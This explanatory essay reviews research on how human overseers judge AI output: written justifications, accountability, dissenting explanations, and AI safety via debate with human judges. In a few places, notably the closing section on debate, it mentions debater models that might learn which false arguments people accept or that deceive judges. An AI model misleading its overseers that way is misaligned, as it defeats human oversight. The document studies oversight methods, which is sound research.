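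Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people in a first experiment and 232 in a second to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. One statement proposed returning Swedish elementary schools to national control. The researchers then went over four of the answers with each participant, after secretly moving two to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what position it implied. The other half also explained why they held that position. All of them could correct an answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

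Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week after that. When they had accepted an altered answer without explaining it, their opinion had shifted towards it by about 20 points at the first check and about 10 points after a week. When they had also argued for the altered answer, the shifts were about 30 and 20 points. After a week, between 40% and 50% of the accepted altered answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original opinion. Among unaltered answers, the figure was 12% in the first experiment and 17% in the second.

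Part of the difference between the two groups may come from who accepted the alterations. People who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the altered ones, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. The difference in correction rates was not statistically reliable, but it may mean that those who went on to defend an altered answer held weaker opinions to begin with. When the researchers counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, people who gave explanations did not shift reliably more than people who didn't.

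The length of the explanation made no detectable difference among people who accepted an altered answer. Among people who corrected one, those who took longer moved slightly further towards the false answer. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false position before realising it wasn't theirs. Arguing for a position may therefore shift people's views even if they abandon the argument, though the people who took longer may also have been less sure of their views from the start.

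Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the shifts as irrational. A person who sees a record of her opinion and finds that she can defend it has some evidence that she holds it. An overseer can reason the same way about her own first verdict. If the reviewer says no on a vague impression and then writes a convincing paragraph about the loop, writing it may persuade her that she had a considered objection all along. Her first "no" really was hers, unlike the altered answers, so she has even less reason to doubt it. However, opinions about school policy may be easier to shift than a judgment about whether code works, which she can check by running it.

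### What this means for an overseer's objection

An overseer who writes a comment arguing against the model's answer is also defending her own verdict, and how writing it affects her probably depends on how far she has already made up her mind.

Suppose the reviewer has seen the model's estimate of a 70% chance of a bug and is still undecided. Arguing against that figure may remind her of a check elsewhere in the program, which may lead her to lower her own estimate. The check is then a real reason for her revised estimate, even though she thought of it while looking for something to say. The car experts' arguments seem to have worked this way, since those who first argued against the figure they heard were less influenced by it in their own estimates. Arguing helps the reviewer only if the model's figure had influenced her too much.

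If she has already rejected the change, the same search is more likely to produce support for her decision, which no longer depends on what she finds. She may still find a real flaw in the model's reasoning, because people seem to be good critics of arguments they disagree with. But she is less likely to notice a flaw in her own objection. Writing the objection may also make her hold her decision more firmly, and the objection may become one of her real reasons for keeping it.

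Her certainty is therefore a poor guide to what happened. It can rise because she found a real flaw, because she defeated an argument that only seemed strong to her, or because she looked for a flaw and found none, which makes her surer that the model is right. A manager who sees only her confident verdict can't tell whether arguing with the model improved her judgment or just made her more attached to the judgment she reached.

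## Whether having to write down reasons improves decisions about AI output

Teams often add comment boxes in the hope that people who must explain a decision will take more care over it. The mechanics and students who argued against a number were told to do so, but the code reviewer filling in an ordinary comment box has only to explain her decision. She can use the box to defend the model's answer as easily as to criticise it.

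### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether having to write down reasons improves decisions about AI output, using a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for revising each draft. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion added an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third drew the wrong conclusion from possible results, and the last moved the hypothesis after a long background passage.

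Every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group of 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision, including decisions to accept.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

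Students who had to give reasons got better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than just becoming more critical overall. The gap in acceptance between the two grew from 16 points to 45. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, while the small rise for sound ones could be due to chance. The difference in how many students accepted every suggestion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

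Other changes to how people see AI advice have not always achieved this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. Richer interfaces changed how often people correctly followed the AI, but didn't help them tell correct advice from incorrect. This suggests that overriding an AI isn't in itself a sign of good judgment, though the two-thirds figure sounds worse than it is, because an AI that is usually right gives people many more chances to overrule it wrongly.

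Tao and colleagues also had a third group of 62 students, who could accept all the suggestions at once, reject them all, or accept some, much as commercial writing tools allow. About 32% accepted them all, which is nearly the same as in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately. Extra clicks alone apparently made little difference. (A software error spoiled the rest of this group's choices, so the researchers didn't use them.)

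The benefit would be smaller in most real work, because models don't normally get half their suggestions wrong. Suppose one suggestion in ten is flawed, and that written reasons still cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41% while leaving sound ones alone. Among 100 suggestions, the number of flaws kept out is:

0.10 × 100 × (0.65 − 0.41) = 2.4

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds when they had to write reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, 100 suggestions would take an extra 37 minutes, or roughly a quarter of an hour for each flaw kept out. That is a short time to spend keeping an endless loop out of payment code, but a long time to spend avoiding a clumsy sentence. The estimate is rough, since people may read differently when flaws are rare.

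### What the students wrote

The written reasons seem much weaker than the decisions. For every flawed suggestion, students who accepted it most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some applied a rule of thumb without checking whether it fitted their own proposal. One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Others justified accepting the change of structure by repeating benefits, such as better flow, from the model's text, which they were supposed to judge.

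Many rejections were no better explained. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, although the flaws had nothing in common.

Twenty-four students rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument or was unrelated to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked why she would offer evidence against her own side. Only 14 students mentioned a possible factual error. Some of these had tried to look up the theory or the journal, some knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong, and some were unsure and wanted to read more.

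The 18 students reached the right verdict, and nothing suggests that they misreported why. But their reason was poor, because academic writers are supposed to address evidence against their position. The same reasoning would lead them to reject a real theory that they ought to discuss, and it would not protect them from an invented theory that supports their position. A teacher who saw only the decisions might think the students had caught the fabrication, but their written reasons, though thin, would show otherwise.

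The students did better with the suggestion that misinterpreted possible results. Most of those who rejected it had found the error in its logic, which they could do by reading carefully, whereas exposing the invented theory required outside knowledge or a search. This suggests that a comment box may prompt people to use what they know but can't supply facts they lack, such as that a journal doesn't exist. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring written reasons will mostly help students who are already well prepared.

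One possible reason decisions improved even though many of the written reasons were poor is that students did useful thinking they didn't write down. A student about to accept a suggestion tries to say what it would add, can't think of anything, and rejects it. She then writes "not really necessary", which records little of the failed attempt that changed her mind. Another student may have thought the matter through but not bothered to explain it, particularly as the exercise was ungraded. A third may have typed the first phrase that would satisfy the form. Neither researchers nor managers could tell from the comments alone which of these had happened.

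The experiment also doesn't show that students who wrote better reasons made better decisions. It only compares students who had to write reasons with students who didn't.

### Was it the writing or the time?

Students who had to write reasons also spent longer on the suggestions, so the extra time may explain the effect. Tao and colleagues attribute the effect to having to give reasons, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate this from the time and effort it takes. They suggest a further test in which some students write something equally long that doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

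Asking students for a reason could also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. The researchers reply that the students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions, which is good evidence that the request didn't make them suspicious of everything. But the hint could still have made them read more closely, since closer reading wouldn't have led them to reject more sound suggestions either.

Earlier work shows that people can become less reliant on an AI without writing anything. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed from medicine the *cognitive forcing function*, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In an online study, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated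 AI offered suggestions and explanations. Some participants had to click a button to see these, some had to decide before seeing them and could then revise, and some had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the picture.

Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

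Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, found that what people do while they are delayed makes a difference, which suggests that delay isn't all that matters. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question may have been useless or even harmful. If only delay mattered, people who answered both should have done best, since they presumably spent the longest on the plan, unless they simply got tired.

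Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, even though those questions were less effective. A company that chose its prompts by asking overseers what helps them would therefore have picked those questions.

Like the task in Tao and colleagues' experiment, a question about assumptions also requires a person to find something in the AI's text and assess it. An empty comment box lets her write "looks fine". A better version of the reviewer's form might ask what would have to be true for the change to be safe, since a careful answer would have to include a limit on the retries.

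### Explaining a judgment after making it

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit from writing down reasons after making a judgment. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous a bug was, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre, by looking at its legs, antennae, wings and spots. They practised 250 times and saw the correct answer each time. In 20 of those rounds, which they couldn't predict, one group had to explain the estimate they had just made so that another person could reproduce it. Good explanations improved their chances of winning a voucher.

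Giving explanations didn't make people more accurate. In a final test, the typical error was 6.2 for people who had given explanations and 5.5 for those who hadn't, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. A second experiment with 110 people and a simpler formula gave errors of 6.2 and 5.8. How well people had learned the task was almost unrelated to how informative their explanations were (correlations of −0.03 and 0.16).

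Explaining an estimate changed only people's confidence in it, which was slightly lower just afterward, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment. By contrast, people can become more certain after resisting someone else's argument. The difference makes sense because these participants had no opponent to defeat, and trying to spell out a rule may have shown them how vague theirs was.

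Timing may explain why Tao's students improved and Hoffmann's participants did not. The students could see the suggestion and could probably still change a decision while writing the reason for it, whereas Hoffmann's participants had already given their answer about a bug when they explained it. But the studies also differ in other ways. The bug task involved no AI, participants explained only 8% of their practice judgments, and they learned the correct answer every time, which may have taught them more than explaining could.

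Whether the code reviewer writes her reasons before or after choosing a verdict could matter a good deal. Many review tools show the verdict buttons and the comment box together, and she may settle on "reject" before she writes her comment. The comment can then still help the author repair the code, but it can improve her verdict only if she is willing to change it.

### When looking for reasons makes a judgment worse

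Writing down reasons before making a judgment can also make the judgment worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Thinking too much*, in which Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

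In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others assessed every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to notice and put into words, then give them too much weight. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, illustrate this with a car buyer who is drawn to a sporty image but talks about petrol consumption because it is easier to justify. Talking about petrol consumption doesn't harm her choice unless she starts to base the choice on it.

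Something like that seems to have happened with the jams. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which is sceptical about the value of unconscious thought, points out that the students' ratings agreed closely with their written reasons. A student who praised a jam's fruitiness also rated it highly. If the reasons influenced the ratings, the students faithfully reported their real grounds, but those grounds weren't good and may not have been behind their first reaction to the taste. A written reason can therefore be honest and accurate and still make a judgment worse. It's also possible that the students adjusted their ratings to look consistent.

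There are other reasons to be cautious about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they wrote from memory and may have focused on features that were easy to recall. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', though five people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Disagreeing with experts about jam is also not obviously a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that the preferences people form after analysing their reasons could be seen as better informed and less impulsive. They reply that people who are left alone often form preferences that satisfy them, and can lose those preferences by analysing them.

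Later results are mixed. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine in which people predicted the winners of college basketball games, a task with right answers. Those who thought about their reasons did worse than those who relied on gut feeling. In Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiment, 153 students read 15 facts about each of four flats, and one group then spent four minutes listing what they liked and disliked. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who answered at once, thought without writing, or did something else for four minutes. The students knew that nobody would collect their lists, so the experiment tested finding reasons without the pressure of having to show them.

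The type of task accounts for some of this disagreement. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning made people worse at an "intuitive" task and better at an "analytic" one. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes a trade-off that would produce this pattern. Intuitive answers can be biased, but deliberate analysis has its own errors, which become more likely as the analysis gets more complex.

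Checking whether a loop has a limit or whether a conclusion follows from a set of results is plainly analytic, so requiring reasons for such work is unlikely to repeat the jam result. The risk is greater when a rater compares two condolence letters written by a model. She may sense that one is warmer, struggle to explain why, notice that the other is better organised, and end up preferring that one. Developers who ask raters for reasons on every kind of task may therefore get better judgments of code but worse judgments of tone.

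The problem is harder with experts, because some of their best reasons may be difficult to put into words even when the question has a right answer. An experienced pathologist may recognise a tissue sample because it resembles one she saw years ago. If she has to write down a reason, she might give a textbook criterion instead.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this worry in their first experiment. The formula for a bug's toxicity multiplied some features together, so people did better by comparing a new bug with ones they remembered than by adding up its features. The researchers expected that having to explain their answers would push people towards rules they could state, and so make them less accurate, but it didn't. Comparison with remembered bugs best accounted for the judgments of 24 of the 49 people who gave explanations and 27 of the 48 who did not. This is reassuring, but these people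 had practised for one session and explained their answers afterwards. A pathologist who has to type a reason before each diagnosis could react differently.

Experts may also have some protection that beginners lack. The MIT Press Reader suggests that trained tasters can explain their preferences because they have learned a vocabulary for fine distinctions. If so, the person most at risk is someone who can judge the work better than she can explain her judgment, like a programmer who has worked on the same system for years but has never taught anyone. A team that counts only objections with checkable reasons will discard correct ones she can't explain, or teach her to attach respectable reasons to them. It could instead let her write that something looks wrong but she can't say what, then ask a second reviewer to look. That entry wouldn't help the author much, but it would reflect her judgment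 more accurately than a made-up reason.

### Who will read the reason, and when

When people write down reasons for an employer, someone may hold those reasons against them, which isn't a risk when they write for a researcher who will never use them. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others *accountability*. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of experiments and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

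In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and don't feel pressed to justify something they have already said or done.

Each condition removes a way to avoid careful thought. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they can adopt its view instead of thinking for themselves. When they have already committed themselves, they can put their effort into defending that commitment. When they can do neither, they have to anticipate objections from any side, which can lead them to notice problems in their own view while they are still free to change it.

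Real workplaces seldom meet these conditions. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The code reviewer probably knows whether her manager likes the reviewing tool. If the manager chose it and often praises it, an approval needs little defence and a rejection needs a lot. If the whole team complains about the tool, the opposite holds. In both cases, she can guess which comment will be welcome before she reads the code.

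People may have to explain how they reached a judgment (*process accountability*) or answer only for whether it turned out well (*outcome accountability*). The usual advice is to ask about the process. Hoffmann and colleagues cite three experiments by De Langhe and colleagues in which asking about the process led to more accurate judgments than asking about the outcome, on tasks where people had to weigh and combine several pieces of information. It made no difference on a task with a more complicated formula.

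The advice rests partly on studies of process accountability, most of which compared it with outcome accountability and had no group that was accountable for nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability might look good only because worrying about outcomes makes people perform worse, which would reconcile the earlier findings with their own. They also report that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in 1996, found no gain in overall accuracy from process accountability. It improved calibration (how closely people's stated confidence matched how often they were right) in one experiment and discrimination (how well their probabilities separated true from false) in another. People who had to explain their process also made more use of irrelevant information. An overseer who wants to look thorough may do the same, mentioning variable names along with the missing limit, so that a reader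 can't tell which of them decided the matter.

Tao's students were hardly accountable in this sense. They were anonymous, nobody graded their reasons, and they had no position on the suggestions to defend. Fear of a critical reader therefore probably doesn't explain why their decisions improved. Tao and colleagues think the effect might be stronger if the work counted towards a grade, because students would put more effort into their reasons. It might, but students often know what their teacher thinks, and some would put that effort into finding the reason the teacher wants.

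The students had to justify agreement as well as disagreement. If a form requires a reason only for rejecting the model's answer, an overseer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject. A tired overseer could well approve a doubtful change to avoid writing the paragraph. Such a form also tends to collect reasons too late, after she has decided to override the model, so anything she writes defends that decision. Approvals leave no explanation to examine, even though they included most of the flawed suggestions in Tao's experiment when nobody asked for reasons.

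## Debate: human judges who are given both sides

An overseer who writes her own objection has to find the flaw herself, and she usually checks her objection less carefully than she would check someone else's. In a debate, models look for the flaw and check the objection, and she only has to choose between their arguments.

### The procedure and the bet behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, up to a limit. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

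According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier for a model than lying. A debater who lies has to get the lie past an equally able opponent, and the judge only has to recognise the lie once the opponent has pointed it out.

In a debate about the payment code, one model would argue for approving the change and the other for rejecting it. The second might point out that the retry loop has no limit. The first would reply that the settings file stops the loop after five attempts, and quote the line. The reviewer, who had not thought of the settings file, could then check that one line instead of the whole change. She would find either that the line is there and the objection fails, or that the first model made a false statement.

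Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears from one side can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is to determine whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A proof would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, but if both players are perfect, the judge can watch a single game and see who wins.

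Real debaters are not perfect, and people misjudge arguments. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify an image from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it, but the experiment did not test how people judge arguments in words. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raises the questions of whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

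### What is left to rationalize

A judge choosing between two arguments has less to invent than someone writing her own, but she can still decide first and find her reasons later. Suppose the reviewer turned against the change when she saw the tool's name. In a debate, the second model gives her a well-phrased account of a defect, which she can sincerely adopt as her reason. Her comment is more likely to be sound because the argument has faced a reply, but it is no more faithful to why she turned against the change.

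She might also choose the side that sounded more confident and then cite its best argument as her reason. Unless the procedure lets her ask questions, neither debater can mention what only she knows, such as the bank's plan to shut down its server for a weekend.

Carro and colleagues summarise early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish's team found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Julian Michael's team found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan's team found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the same setup. When Zachary Kenton's team removed the hidden text that year, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering alone. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help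 most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

### A second model that disagrees

A team can give an overseer both sides without a full debate. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested the simplest version, in which a second model gives the opposite answer and its own explanation. They asked 178 people to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine and which came from writers who had never stayed at the hotel. Everyone saw the verdicts of the same program, an older kind of text classifier that was wrong about eight of the reviews. Its explanations consisted of highlighted words.

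One group saw only the program's verdict, and another also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw all of this plus a second program's opposite verdict and the words that supported that one. The last group saw the words for and against the verdict, all from the first program.

People who saw the second program's dissent accepted fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw one explanation (p < 0.001) or both kinds of evidence from a single program (p = 0.009). The second comparison shows that the benefit didn't come just from seeing words on both sides. It may have come from learning that another program disagreed, whatever words it highlighted. The experiment can't test this because no group saw a dissenting verdict without an explanation.

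Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that dissent reduced overreliance without making people reject good advice, but their test was too weak to establish that. The program was right about 60% of the reviews. If dissent made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong, the effect on accuracy would be:

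0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 10 = −2 points

A drop of two points would be hard to detect with about 45 people in each group. The dissent may therefore have made participants more doubtful without making them better at telling good verdicts from bad ones.

A later paper, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), found clearer gains from choosing when to show the other side. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors who at first disagreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis went on to accept it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

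Some participants saw a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, whenever their trust was high. In those cases, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and final decisions became more accurate. Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared on every problem, and in one version of the task they made people with high trust do worse than if they had seen none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations when they always appear. An overseer who reads a debate on every case might also start to skim.

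The arguments were probably not the only cause of the drop in overreliance. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, although it gave people nothing new to read. Real overseers seldom learn the right answer after each decision, so their trust may be harder to track.

### Judges on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested full debates in five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one of them true, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that it only funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

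Each participant first said whether they thought the development existed, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those in the main debate condition then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement, which was true half the time.

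The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% (p = .028) | 51.25% → 48.75% (p = 1.0) |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

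In consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones, as we would expect if they followed whatever the model argued. After a debate, they abandoned wrong answers about three times as often as right ones. If they had only used the debate to defend their first choice, they would have kept wrong answers as often as right ones.

The gain is less impressive given that the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. It finished with 53 right answers out of 92, which is not reliably better than guessing. Its final lead of nine points over the consultancy group is also small enough to be chance with groups of this size. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that their final answers were accurate.

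Their starting beliefs still strongly influenced their answers. Among people who correctly believed that the development existed, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those who didn't, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading an argument for the true one. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own. The beliefs were also weak and about unfamiliar subjects, so they should be easier to change than an expert's conviction or her opinion about a tool she uses every day.

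Another condition comes closer to testing what persuaded people. For example, after a debate about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight. Someone who came to believe that supersonic airliners existed should do better on this question too, while someone who merely preferred one debater's style might not.

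The experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit of debate transfers to a related question. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues say the benefit seems to transfer, because the second figure is close to the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But their test against guessing had a corrected p-value of 1.0, and the difference between the two debate conditions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

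Judges were right more often when they were confident after a debate. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did, while accuracy fell slightly, so a rating of 75 could correspond to a different accuracy after consultancy than after debate.

Discussing the verdict afterwards seems to have raised confidence without improving judgment. In one experiment, people who had read a debate discussed it with others in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Defending their verdicts may have made them more confident, as resisting an argument does. Agreement from others could also have reassured them.

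Combining verdicts without discussion worked better. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. A team using several overseers to judge a debate may do best to collect their verdicts before they discuss it.

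Each question came down to one fact, so the task was simpler than much real oversight. No outside expert had checked the statements. The debaters also had not been trained to win debates, and a model trained to win might learn which false arguments people tend to accept.

### Judges who already disagree

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a topic where people held stronger opinions. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The judges assessed whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both with access to relevant sources, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The researchers compared 448 debate sessions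 with 448 consultancy sessions.

| | Mainstream, debate | Mainstream, consultancy | Sceptical, debate | Sceptical, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Sessions that changed a wrong answer to a right one | 15.5% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Sessions that changed a right answer to a wrong one | 8.6% | 22.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

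(Some of the rates of change are calculated from other figures in the paper.)

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was statistically significant overall (ten points) and among mainstream judges (about 15 points), but not among sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues say that mainstream judges benefited most, but a direct test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

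As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did. It did better because fewer people gave up correct answers. A judge may be right about masks but unable to answer a fluent argument that she is wrong, and in a debate the other model provides a rebuttal.

Adding an opponent also makes judges less likely to abandon wrong answers. Judges who started out wrong changed their minds 74.7% of the time when a lone consultant argued for the truth, but only about 45% of the time in a debate, where one debater defended their mistake. Judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer 50.7% of the time when a consultant argued against them, compared with about 15% in a debate. A debate gives a judge a capable advocate for whatever she believes at the start, which is useful if she is right but gives her ready-made material for rationalization if she is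 wrong.

Judges sometimes abandoned a view even when an advocate defended it. In 90 consultancy sessions, the consultant defended a wrong answer that the judge had already chosen, and judges abandoned it in 18.9% of them. When the consultant defended a right answer that the judge had already chosen, judges abandoned it in 10.4% of sessions. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits the finding that people can spot weaknesses in the case for their own view when someone else makes it.

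Debate also led to more accurate confidence than consultancy, in which judges heard only one side. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than if they had always answered 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they gave ratings above 80. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate.

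### When the judge knows which answer the model prefers

In both experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time, but most models that people consult are right more often than that. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it didn't. If a consultant were right 70% of the time and judges responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be:

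0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

That equals the accuracy they reached with debate. With a better model, listening to one side would give more right verdicts overall. But when the model was wrong, judges would still be right only 37% of the time, and catching those cases is the purpose of oversight. (The calculation assumes that the questions a model gets wrong are no harder for people to judge, which is optimistic.)

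Recchia and colleagues found much the same pattern with a model that was usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before this conversation, half the participants read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. The researchers borrowed this idea from the work on considering the opposite, but the model, not the participants, came up with the arguments.

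People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who didn't. The difference was not statistically reliable, and neither group beat the model's 75%. But people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The second comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average, probably because the other group deferred more to a model that was usually right.

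The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For every question, participants stated a probability, read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and stated a probability again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half the participants received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

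People who had the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions on it were likely to guide research usefully. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants, who earned $15 each for most of their correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and participants may have counted each claim they could verify as support for the conclusion. Another explanation is that GPT-4 learned from the same kind of web pages participants were reading. If those pages are misleading on a subject, even an unbiased reader could be misled.

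A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106. These scores are weak evidence, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but they suggest that seeing the answer may make people's results more alike. If so, one overseer would be less likely to catch what the others miss.

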